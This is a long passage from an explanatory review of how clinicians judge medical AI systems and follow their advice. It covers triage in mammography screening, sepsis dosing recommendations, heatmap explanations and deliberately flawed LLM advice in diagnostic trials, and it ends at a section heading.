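Al-Bazzaz and colleagues inferred the effect of triage from a study in which half of the women had cancer, an unusually high proportion. No software sorted the mammograms. The researchers think the radiologists, who did not know the proportion, gradually realised that cancer was common and became quicker to suspect it. A radiologist working through a list that an AI had marked "high risk" would presumably do the same.

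Such a change is not necessarily a mistake, because the same faint shadow is much more likely to be cancer when half of the women on the list have the disease than in ordinary screening.

A triage tool can influence a diagnosis without giving any advice about what is in the image. The radiologist relies on it when she lets its sorting affect how suspicious she is. This improves her decisions if the sorting is accurate, but if the tool mistakenly puts a cancer on the low-risk list, she will probably be less suspicious when she reads that image. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect sensitivity to fall on a low-risk list, but they did not test one.

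The comparison with the original screening is also loose. Different radiologists made those decisions in real clinical work, and they knew about earlier biopsies and any symptoms the women had reported. Some of the large difference in sensitivity and specificity may come from these factors rather than from the proportion of cancer.

The results for concurrent support compare the same three radiologists with and without AI, so they are better evidence of how people respond to the software. With AI, the radiologists found 16 cancers they had previously missed but missed 39 they had previously found. They also recalled 53 healthy women instead of 124. Both changes brought them closer to the AI's balance between missed cancers and false alarms. The researchers had set the AI's threshold to match the specificity of average radiologists in ordinary screening, which made it much stricter about flagging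 cases than these radiologists had become.

In the two reading positions, radiologists changed 66 and 102 decisions from suspicious to normal, and only two and four from normal to suspicious. They mostly changed their minds about mildly suspicious images, and seldom about images with strong or multiple signs of cancer. Of the changes to normal, 38% in one position and 31% in the other were wrong. This fits other mammography research in which radiologists, especially less experienced ones, followed an AI's errors.

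Al-Bazzaz and colleagues describe two things that people call automation bias. A radiologist may accept an AI's suggestions so uncritically that she makes more mistakes of every kind. Or she may adopt the AI's threshold, and so miss more cancers but raise fewer false alarms, or the reverse. They think a screening programme could use the second effect deliberately, for example to make radiologists more consistent with each other. Whoever sets the software's threshold would then partly set the radiologists' threshold too, and should take responsibility for both.

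Every radiologist read the images without AI first, so the study cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of seeing the same images again. Average reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds, and practice may account for some of that. A group that read the images twice without AI would have helped separate the two effects.

An AI's position in a screening programme can also affect the results when no clinician reacts to it. Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024), in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, simulated three arrangements with 249,402 Danish screening mammograms. The AI replaced the first reader in one and the second reader in another. In the third, called triage, it read the lowest-risk and highest-risk cases alone, and two radiologists read the rest. Each arrangement roughly halved the number of human readings. Compared with two radiologists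 reading every case, sensitivity did not change significantly when the AI replaced the first reader, fell by 1.6 percentage points when it replaced the second, and rose by 1.3 points with triage.

The second readers in this programme were more experienced and more accurate than the first, so replacing them removed the stronger group of readers. The radiologists had made all their decisions years earlier without AI, and the researchers simulated some of the decisions about disagreements, so none of the differences can come from trust in the software. If a hospital gets worse results after moving its software to a new position, it would have to check whose work the software had replaced before concluding that its staff had begun to trust it too much or too little.

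## How do clinicians judge whether a system is competent?

Few clinicians ever see the system they use carefully tested on their own patients, and the evidence that is easiest to get is often the least informative. They judge the system's competence from published results, how often its answers match their own, what colleagues do, the reasons it displays and sometimes what later happens to the patient.

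### Published results

A published accuracy figure is usually based on far more cases than one doctor could follow up. It applies to the patients and equipment in the study, so a doctor with different patients can't assume the system will be as accurate for them. For a system that recommends treatments, there may be no accuracy figure.

The AI Clinician is a program that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive care patients with sepsis. Its developers sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and treatments into 25 combinations of the two doses. The program estimates from past patients' records which combination leads to the fewest deaths in each state.

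Researchers cannot observe what would have happened to a past patient on a different dose, so they have to estimate it from patients who did receive that dose, and those patients may have differed in ways the records do not show. For example, if doctors tended to give less fluid to people who were already recovering, a program could wrongly learn that less fluid makes people recover. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that models of this kind could reduce deaths from sepsis from around 13% to around 5%. It adds that all such evaluations used past data, and that critics find the AI Clinician's advice often departs from doctors' best understanding.

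Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors how important different kinds of evidence would be to their use of an AI system. On a five-point scale, the doctors rated randomised trials 3.33 on average and observational studies 3.01. The difference was statistically significant but small, considering how much more a randomised trial could establish.

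### Agreement with one's own diagnosis

A clinician can compare a system's answer with her own. For *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 Dutch heart specialists about a program designed to rule out coronary artery disease from routine patient records. Eight saw it as a benefit that the program could clarify or verify their own analysis.

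Agreement between a doctor and a system is a good check on a diagnosis if the two make different mistakes. Take again a doctor who is right about 80% of patients and a system that is right about 90%, with independent errors. Among 1,000 patients, they agree on about 740 and are both right about 720, so a diagnosis they share is correct 97% of the time. Now suppose that 80 of the system's 100 mistakes are on patients the doctor also gets wrong. They agree on 860 patients, but 80 of the shared diagnoses are wrong, so a shared diagnosis is correct only 91% of the time. The doctor would probably feel more reassured in this second case, because the system agrees with her more often.

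A doctor and a system can make the same error for ordinary reasons. The developers may have trained the system on diagnoses by doctors who share her habits, or she and the system may both be using an out-of-date list of the patient's drugs. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the LLM's suggestions moved towards the doctor's when it was given her answers first.

Agreement is even less useful for scoring a system. If their errors are independent, the system will match the doctor in the example in 74% of cases, although it is right in 90%. A perfect system would match her in 80%, and only a system that repeated all her mistakes would match her in 100%.

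In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 cases. Clinicians accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these and were right in 379. They rejected it in the other 104, and only 33 of their final diagnoses were right. Even professors of otology were right in only 11 of the 26 cases in which they overruled it. When clinicians initially disagreed with this system, they were therefore wrong more often than it was. With a worse system, the opposite would have been true, and clinicians could not have known from the disagreement itself which kind of system they were using.

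### What colleagues do

A colleague who has followed up a system's results for a year knows something useful about it. If nine others use the system because she does, their use adds no evidence to hers, but a newcomer to the department will see ten satisfied users.

Colleagues' use of a system may also show only that they tolerate it because it causes little trouble. Sivaraman and colleagues describe two early-warning systems for sepsis that hospital staff came to accept after initial doubts. They suggest that this was partly because clinicians who did not trust the warnings could easily ignore them. They also report that introducing such systems has generally not changed treatment or patients' outcomes.

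Nagendran and colleagues directly tested how other doctors' decisions influence prescribing. In a computer exercise, 86 doctors each prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for 16 patients. For some patients they had no advice, and for others they saw the doses other doctors had prescribed, the AI Clinician's dose, or the AI Clinician's dose with an explanation. Compared with the average dose without advice, fluid prescriptions differed by 70 ml an hour when doctors saw other doctors' doses and by 90 ml an hour when they saw the AI's. For both fluid and the vasopressor, only the AI's effect was statistically significant.

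This doesn't show that the doctors thought the AI more competent than their colleagues. The colleagues' doses were real and differed in size from the AI's, so they may have given the doctors less reason to change their own. The measure also counts 50 ml more and 50 ml less as the same change, so it shows that doctors responded to the advice but not whether they moved towards it.

### Waiting for the outcome

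Patient outcomes should be the best evidence of whether a system is competent, but clinicians often learn them late or not at all. A cancer that an image-reading system missed may be found two years later at a different hospital, where nobody thinks to tell the radiologist.

Clinicians also learn about some kinds of error more readily than others. Suppose an image-reading program flags 100 of 1,000 women, 40 of whom have cancer, and clears 900, 10 of whom have cancer. The flagged women have biopsies and the rest go home. The radiologist soon learns about the 60 false alarms but not the 10 missed cancers. The program seems to her to find every cancer, but its sensitivity is 80%.

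Following the advice can also change the outcome, so the outcome may not show whether the advice was right. If a sepsis alarm leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the alarm may seem to have been false. If a patient dies after receiving the recommended dose of a drug, the dose may have been wrong or the patient may have been beyond help.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) removed the delay and the missing results in two online experiments, reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. Physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one after another. An AI had labelled half of the patients "highly sensitive" to a new drug and half "lowly sensitive". For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were worthless because both groups responded to the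 drug in the same way. The drug was moderately effective in the first experiment and had no effect in the second.

| | Effective drug (105 physicians) | Useless drug (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug, either label | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug, either label | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
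| Judged effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Judged effectiveness for "lowly sensitive" patients (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct judgement for both | 50 | 0 |

The physicians largely followed the AI's labels when treating patients, and after seeing 60 results they still believed that the drug worked better for the "highly sensitive" group. In the second experiment, they also believed that an ineffective drug was quite effective. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among anonymous internet users, so medical training does not seem to have protected the physicians much.

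Physicians rated the AI's reliability only in the first experiment. Their average rating was 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". They gave this rating once, at the end, so it cannot indicate whether the results had lowered their opinion. The rating also did not predict how closely a physician's treatment choices followed the labels.

The physicians' choices made the error harder to see. In the first experiment, the average physician gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" ones. At the recovery rates in the table, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would have recovered. A physician who counted recoveries under each label, without allowing for who had received the drug, would have concluded that the AI was right. In the second experiment, equal numbers recovered in the two groups, but physicians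 left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had little chance to notice that such patients recovered anyway. Vinas and colleagues give a similar account, in which people bias what they observe by using a treatment where they expect it to work.

A single patient could not prove a label wrong either. A "lowly sensitive" patient who recovers after taking the drug could be an exception, so a physician can detect the error only by comparing recovery rates across the groups. This may be why other research has found outcome feedback more useful. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) cites an experiment by Ahn and colleagues, outside medicine, in which feedback on outcomes affected trust and performance more than explanations did.

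The physicians' judgements were partly defensible. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, even identical recovery rates could not have ruled out a real difference of nearly 30 percentage points. The instructions did not mention whether anyone had tested the AI, and Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to it over an unfamiliar disease might have been reasonable. A score of 67.6 for a drug that did nothing is harder to defend, but the participants were self-described doctors from a recruitment website, and they had no history, test results or other treatments to consider.

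Behavioral trust depends on this kind of experience, but the physicians' beliefs still did not match the system's performance after they had seen 60 outcomes. A hospital that wants its staff to learn from outcomes would do better to calculate recovery rates for them than to rely on doctors' memories of their patients.

### Following half the advice

Even a hospital that calculated the rates would have trouble judging advice about sepsis, because the effect of a particular dose on a particular patient is largely unknowable. To study how clinicians respond to advice that is this hard to judge, Sivaraman and colleagues showed 24 intensive-care clinicians the AI Clinician's recommendations for real past patients and asked them to think aloud as they chose treatments.

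Some clinicians ignored the AI in every decision, and others accepted at least part of its advice every time. A third group accepted or overrode each recommendation as a whole. The rest did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. They weighed the parts of a recommendation separately and followed, rejected or delayed each one. For example, a clinician might start the vasopressor the AI recommended but give more fluid than it advised.

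The AI Clinician evaluates pairs of fluid and vasopressor doses given over time, and any estimate of the lives it could save assumes that doctors follow them. Negotiation seems sensible because it lets doctors use what they know about the patient, but a doctor who takes the vasopressor dose and changes the fluid has chosen a treatment that neither the program's estimates nor her usual practice supports. Sivaraman and colleagues warn that this partial reliance could affect the treatment's effectiveness in unknown ways. It also can't be seen in simple agreement rates, which count a doctor as either following the advice or not.

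The clinicians also saw explanations for some of the AI's recommendations. These made them consider the AI more useful and feel more confident in their own decisions, but did not seem to change how often they agreed with it. The explanations gave no evidence that the AI's advice was better, and since nobody knew the right treatment, the study cannot show whether the extra confidence was deserved.

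### Explanations and biased models

A system's explanations seem to offer trust based on understanding, because they are meant to show why it gave its answer. For a scan, the explanation is often a heatmap, which colours the areas that most influenced the result. For a prediction based on patient records, it may be a list of the most influential measurements. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a system's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

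Clinicians can review a system's logic only if they can see when it is faulty. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they can, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They diagnosed two patients without AI and six with it. For three of the six, the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and for the other three from a deliberately biased one. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps.

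Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. The heatmaps recovered about two points of the loss, but this improvement was not statistically significant. Its confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a moderate benefit remains possible. But even a 7.2-point gain would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

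One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, well outside the lungs. The University of Michigan shows an X-ray of a patient whom some clinicians wrongly diagnosed with pneumonia. To catch the error, a clinician had to notice that the heatmap highlighted the wrong areas, work out that the model was estimating age, and decide that this made its prediction worthless. Some may have thought it reasonable for the model to consider age, since pneumonia is more common in old people.

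In the study by Nagendran and colleagues, the explanation was a list of the measurements that had most influenced the recommended dose. Adding the list did not increase the AI's effect on prescriptions. Fluid doses differed from those of unadvised doctors by 85 ml an hour with the list and 90 ml without it. Doctors rated the explanations only about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and their ratings did not predict how closely they followed the advice that came with them.

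Several doctors in that study complained that the listed measurements made no physiological sense. Nagendran and colleagues point out that an AI may be valuable because it finds patterns doctors do not see, but that an explanation based on an unfamiliar pattern will look wrong to a doctor. Judging a system by whether its reasons seem plausible can therefore mean judging it again by whether it agrees with the doctor, in this case about how the body works.

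Other studies have also found that explanations add little to the advice itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that when 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's prediction and to 88.5% with a heatmap as well, but the second gain was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, some explanations clearly increased understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the 118 participants were not experts and the results were their own ratings.

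In the breast cancer experiment by Rezaeian and colleagues, more explanation did not always improve clinicians' trust or diagnoses. Twenty-eight clinicians first judged ten breast images without the AI, then ten in each of four conditions. The first condition showed only the AI's classification of the tissue as healthy, benign or malignant. The second added the probability of each class, the third added the tumour's estimated location, and the fourth also marked which parts of that location were more and less certain.

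Everyone went through the conditions in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the later results. The AI was 81% accurate, which implies about two wrong answers in a typical set of ten. So a clinician would have had few errors to catch in any condition, and few chances to learn whether an explanation looked different when the AI was wrong.

Some favourable studies could not have found this problem because they gave clinicians only correct diagnostic advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges this limitation, and Gaube and colleagues' experiment with annotated X-rays also had it.

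### Why a convincing explanation may reveal so little

An explanation helps a clinician detect errors only if it tends to look different when the system is wrong. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 850 are right, and a plausible explanation accompanies 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. The clinician sees plausible explanations for 765 right answers and 120 wrong ones. An answer with a plausible explanation is therefore right 86% of the time, hardly better than the 85% she could have assumed without the explanation. An answer with an implausible explanation is still right 74% of the time, so rejecting it would usually be a mistake.

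Plausible explanations would be much more useful if they accompanied only 20% of the wrong answers. An answer with a plausible explanation would then be right 96% of the time, and one with an implausible explanation would be wrong 59% of the time. A clinician cannot tell from one explanation which of these situations she is in. To find out, she would need to see many explanations of answers she knew were right and many of answers she knew were wrong.

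Heatmaps are a weak basis for judging competence because they show which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not how the model used them. Fluid in the lungs from heart failure and a lung infection can both produce a bright patch in the same area of an image. If the model misclassifies one as the other, the heatmap may still highlight the right place. A clinician who would have examined the same area may take this as a sign that the model reasoned as she would have.

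The mere presence of an explanation can also reassure people. Nagendran and colleagues describe a non-medical experiment in which explanations made participants respond more strongly to an AI's advice, but good explanations had no more effect than poor ones. They also mention a study of a tool for choosing psychiatric drugs, in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately bad recommendations.

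### Reasoning that a doctor can check

Some newer systems let clinicians examine the evidence for themselves. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) developed and evaluated AICare, which estimates risks for patients with kidney failure and for pregnant women who may give birth early. It charts the patient's risk over successive visits and lists the factors that most influenced it. A doctor can open any factor to see the underlying measurements, compare them with those of other patients, and read a short recommendation written by an LLM.

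Sixteen kidney specialists and obstetricians assessed patients with and without AICare. With it, they reported less mental effort and were more confident in their diagnoses, but their accuracy was about the same. A study this small could easily have missed a modest change in accuracy. If accuracy did not change, the extra confidence was an improvement only for doctors who had been too unsure.

Doctors' confidence can rise even as their accuracy falls. In the pilot study *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, 50 general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing fictitious AI advice. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points, while the doctors' confidence in their decisions rose by 5.7 points.

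Doctors' use of AICare is more encouraging. Senior doctors examined more of the data, apparently looking for reasons to disagree, and tended to take slightly longer. Junior doctors explored it less and used AICare mainly to organise their own analysis. Doctors did not necessarily lose trust in AICare when its reasoning conflicted with their intuition, provided that the patient's data supported that reasoning. Support from the data is a better basis for trust than agreement, because doctors check the system's reasoning against facts about the patient as well as their own opinions. But a junior doctor who adopts the system's structure without examining the data behind it has not made this check.

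Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, studied a different kind of visible reasoning. They call an AI agentic if it can use outside tools, such as a literature search or a clinical calculator, while it works on a case, and the user can see what each tool returned. They tested OpenAI's o3 with and without its tools, and GPT-4o, an older model that answered without showing any reasoning. Three physicians judged the output on 315 written cases with images, mostly about diagnosis or treatment.

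The physicians preferred the reasoning of the version with tools in 84.1% of cases. When they ranked the three final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them, the version with tools came first in 48.9% of cases, the version without tools in 32.1% and GPT-4o in 19.0%. Yan and colleagues call this ranking "behavioral trust", but it measures what physicians said they would do rather than actual reliance, and LaRosa and Danks use the term differently.

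Yan and colleagues compared the rankings with the accuracy of the answers and report that some over-reliance on wrong agentic answers remained. They counted a case as over-reliance if a physician ranked a wrong answer first. But physicians had to rank one of the three answers first even when all three were wrong, so some of these cases may show only that the physician thought one wrong answer was better than the other two. A correct answer ranked low could also count as "algorithmic aversion" even if the physician had only placed it behind another correct answer. The rankings are therefore a poor estimate of how often physicians would follow wrong advice or reject right advice.

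The physicians' preference for visible tools does not by itself show whether they recognised better reasoning or were impressed by signs of thoroughness. In one case, a 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma had a very fast heartbeat. The version without tools recommended adenosine, the standard first treatment. The version with tools searched the guidelines, found that adenosine is dangerous for patients with her kind of asthma, and correctly recommended verapamil. A physician can confirm the danger by opening the guideline, without trusting the AI, but learns very little about whether the answer is right by noticing only that the AI searched for something.

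## When do clinicians follow advice that is wrong?

Much of the early evidence on wrong automated advice comes from mammography. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram so that the radiologist looks at them again. It can put a false prompt on something harmless, which the radiologist can examine and dismiss, or it can leave a cancer unmarked, so that she has no prompt to look at it again.

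Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later documented it in clinical decision support, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). A press release from the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), mentions several studies in which introducing computer-aided detection (CAD) could make radiologists perform worse. In 2020, Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman asked whether readers search less carefully because they expect CAD to catch what they miss. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites that experiment as showing that doctors detected significantly less when they expected the software's support.

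### Cancers without a mark

*Automation bias in action*, a recent eye-tracking study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, tested how missing and false prompts from a modern AI system affect mammogram readers. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpreted mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial system that marked suspicious areas and scored each mark. The 60 cases analysed included an unusually large number of the system's mistakes. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked something harmless in 14 of the 20 cases without cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the full results, which were published in *Radiology* in July 2026.

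The readers' median sensitivity on cancers the system had missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. But specificity on healthy cases with a false prompt rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. In one of these healthy cases, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI, and only two did with it. The AI had made three marks on that case, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. The researchers counted the marks as errors, but a reader who was already worried may have found such low scores reassuring.

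Both results could also come from a stricter threshold for recalling women rather than from less careful searching. Radiologists in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues adopted such a threshold from the software. The eye-tracking data are only weak evidence that readers searched less carefully. On the missed cancers, they fixated on 0.44 points a second with AI and 0.47 without it, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These differences of about 5% seem too small to explain why sensitivity almost halved.

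### Wrong categories for mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested more explicit wrong advice. In the study, 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed an AI was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

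| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was correct. Experience made a large difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even the most experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in practice, then chose the wrong category more than half the time. Dratsch told RSNA that he had expected wrong suggestions to affect the less experienced readers and was surprised that they affected the experts too.

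Inexperienced readers were also more likely than the others to follow suggested categories that were too high. The researchers measured this bias on their own scale, and it averaged 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers. A healthy woman who is given too high a category can be sent for tests she doesn't need.

The table can't be converted directly into rates of over-reliance. BI-RADS has several categories, so a radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion could still choose another wrong category. The inexperienced readers' 80.2% error rate is therefore an upper limit on how often they followed the wrong advice. Also, nobody read the images without suggestions, so some of these errors might have occurred anyway.

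Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that the radiologists' answers had no consequences for any patient. The errors could have biased the result in either direction. A radiologist who notices several bad suggestions may become more careful than she would with a system that is nearly always right. But the researchers chose where to place the errors, and real errors may be easier to spot than the ones they placed.

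### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

An LLM's advice usually comes with reasons, and a doctor can choose whether to ask for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested such advice between 20 June and 15 August 2025. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

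The researchers assigned 22 doctors to each of two groups. Both groups could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations for each of six cases, alongside their usual reference sources. One group received the original recommendations, which had no errors. For the other group, the researchers put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

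Three doctors scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. They considered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The researchers also scored the diagnosis each participant thought most likely.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
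| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The raw difference is one group's average subtracted from the other's. The adjusted difference is a statistical model's estimate of what the gap would be if the groups had been alike in other respects that affect scores. Random assignment makes groups similar on average, but with only 22 doctors in each, one group can easily end up stronger than the other. Since the adjustment widened the gap, the doctors who received the errors probably started with a slight advantage. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists an enrolment of 50, six more than the results cover, and losing even a few doctors can unbalance groups this small.

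The score for the most likely diagnosis gave partial credit. According to the trial registration on MedPath, the best diagnosis earned 18 points, a clinically reasonable alternative nine and a wrong one none. Some of the lost points therefore came from acceptable alternatives, so the score is not the share of cases a doctor got right.

These averages probably understate the effect of a planted error, because only three of the flawed group's six cases contained one. If the other three were unaffected, the whole 14-point gap came from the flawed cases, and the average drop in each was about 28 points. The errors presumably did not affect doctors who never opened the advice, so the drop among those who read it may have been larger. But the 28-point estimate would be too high if doctors who spotted an error then began to doubt the correct advice in other cases.

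The control group received correct advice, so the trial measures the effect of wrong advice compared with correct advice, not how either group would have done without AI. If the doctors would have scored 79% alone, correct advice raised the control group's score by about six points and flawed advice lowered the other group's score by about as much. If they would have scored 73% alone, the flawed set of recommendations did no net harm, and nearly all of the raw gap between the groups comes from the benefit of correct advice.

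An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, did compare AI with no AI. Fifty US doctors worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4, scoring a median of 76% with it and 74% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the doctors in Pakistan had gained as little from correct advice, most of the gap Qazi and colleagues found would represent harm from wrong advice. But the trials used different cases, and Goh's doctors had to get advice from GPT-4 themselves, whereas Qazi and colleagues supplied it.

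Experiments that include unaided decisions have found that clinicians are less accurate with wrong advice than with none. Biased models had this effect in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study in which 223 health professionals were also significantly less accurate with wrong AI recommendations than on their own.

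The AI course did not fully protect these doctors from following wrong advice. Every participant had taken it, so the trial can't show whether it helped, did harm or made no difference.

### Wrong advice from any source

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial by Qazi and colleagues shows the effect of wrong information in general, not of a bias towards automation. Doctors who consulted a textbook with errors in three chapters, or a respected colleague who was wrong about three patients, might have lost as many points. The trial had no such comparison group, so it cannot rule this out.

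The best evidence on this point supports the objection. Gaube and colleagues gave doctors the same X-ray advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a radiologist, and the label made no significant difference to how well the doctors handled it. Sánchez similarly concludes from research of this design that over-reliance reflects how clinicians take advice under uncertainty. The X-ray trial scored the doctors' answers but not how they had checked the advice, so it cannot distinguish automation bias from careful judgement that went wrong.

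So the objection to the trial's title is valid. It matters less to a patient, who is no better off if the doctor would also have believed a bad textbook. But it matters to hospitals. If doctors trust whatever looks authoritative, a warning about AI will achieve little, and a hospital should concentrate on how often each of its sources is wrong and how easily staff can check it.

Software differs from a colleague in ways that neither the trial nor the objection addresses. A flaw in a widely used system can reach every hospital that installs it, while a colleague's mistaken belief affects only the patients she is asked about. A doctor can also often hear that a colleague is unsure. The advice Gaube and colleagues used was a short report on an X-ray, so their result may not hold for an LLM that gives a long argument for its advice.

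### What makes over-reliance more likely?

Researchers have tested expertise more than any other condition. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. The mammography results fit this, as does *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with and without AI. Automation bias occurred in 36.1% of the cases where the researchers had deliberately made the AI's answer wrong, and the least experienced radiologists were the most susceptible. Adding a heatmap roughly halved the rate, a much better result than Jabbour and colleagues obtained, but the study had only six readers.

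A clinician's experience does not reliably show whether they will follow wrong advice. In Gaube and colleagues' first experiment, experience did not predict which doctors would be "susceptible", meaning that they accepted both wrong diagnoses. Researchers also cannot assign experience at random, so senior and junior doctors may differ in other ways, such as confidence.

Less experienced doctors also have the most to gain from a system. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that an LLM's suggestions improved these doctors' diagnoses of rare blood diseases but not specialists'. Much of the gain disappeared when the LLM's answers were biased. A hospital that kept junior doctors from using the system, to protect them from its errors, would also lose most of its benefit.

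Some evidence suggests that people defer more when advice is hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that automation bias increases when an output is harder to verify. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, wrong advice did the most damage when the disease was in a part of the X-ray that readers often overlook. But doctors make more mistakes on such cases even without advice, so only a comparison with unaided readings could show whether the extra errors came from over-reliance or from the difficulty of the case.

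Sánchez suggests that this is why AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at the area it covers, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. He presents this as a hypothesis because the trials did not test it.

Seeing the advice first also made the veterinary radiologists studied by Fogliato and colleagues more likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. The effect on accuracy was small, and Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in doctors' overall scores between using an LLM before and after making their own assessment. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* nevertheless proposes that radiologists read the images unaided and record their impression before seeing the AI's output.

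Time pressure is a plausible reason clinicians follow wrong advice, but these studies did not test it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* quotes an editorial by Rohan Khera and colleagues, who expected "the usual time pressures" to compound errors from automation bias. The protocol for Qazi and colleagues' trial proposes that mounting cognitive demands may lower the quality of decisions. However, both groups in the trial had an average of 12.5 minutes for each case, so comparing them does not show what effect a shorter or longer limit would have had.

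Another proposal is the "fluency trap" described in NEJM Clinician, in which an LLM's errors sound so reasonable that doctors accept them. Sánchez found no study that tested this directly. Qazi and colleagues varied whether the advice was correct, not how it sounded. To test the effect of wording, researchers could give two groups of doctors the same wrong diagnosis, one in confident, polished prose and the other in hesitant notes, and compare how often each group accepted it.

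Fear of blame might make clinicians either more or less likely to follow wrong advice. The computer scientist Allan Tucker suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that agreeing with an AI may feel safer than defending a decision to overrule it. Dratsch told RSNA that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias. The two ideas are compatible if a hospital holds doctors responsible both for accepting the system's errors and for wrongly overruling it. If the hospital investigates only the overrides, Tucker's prediction seems more likely.

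### Real patients

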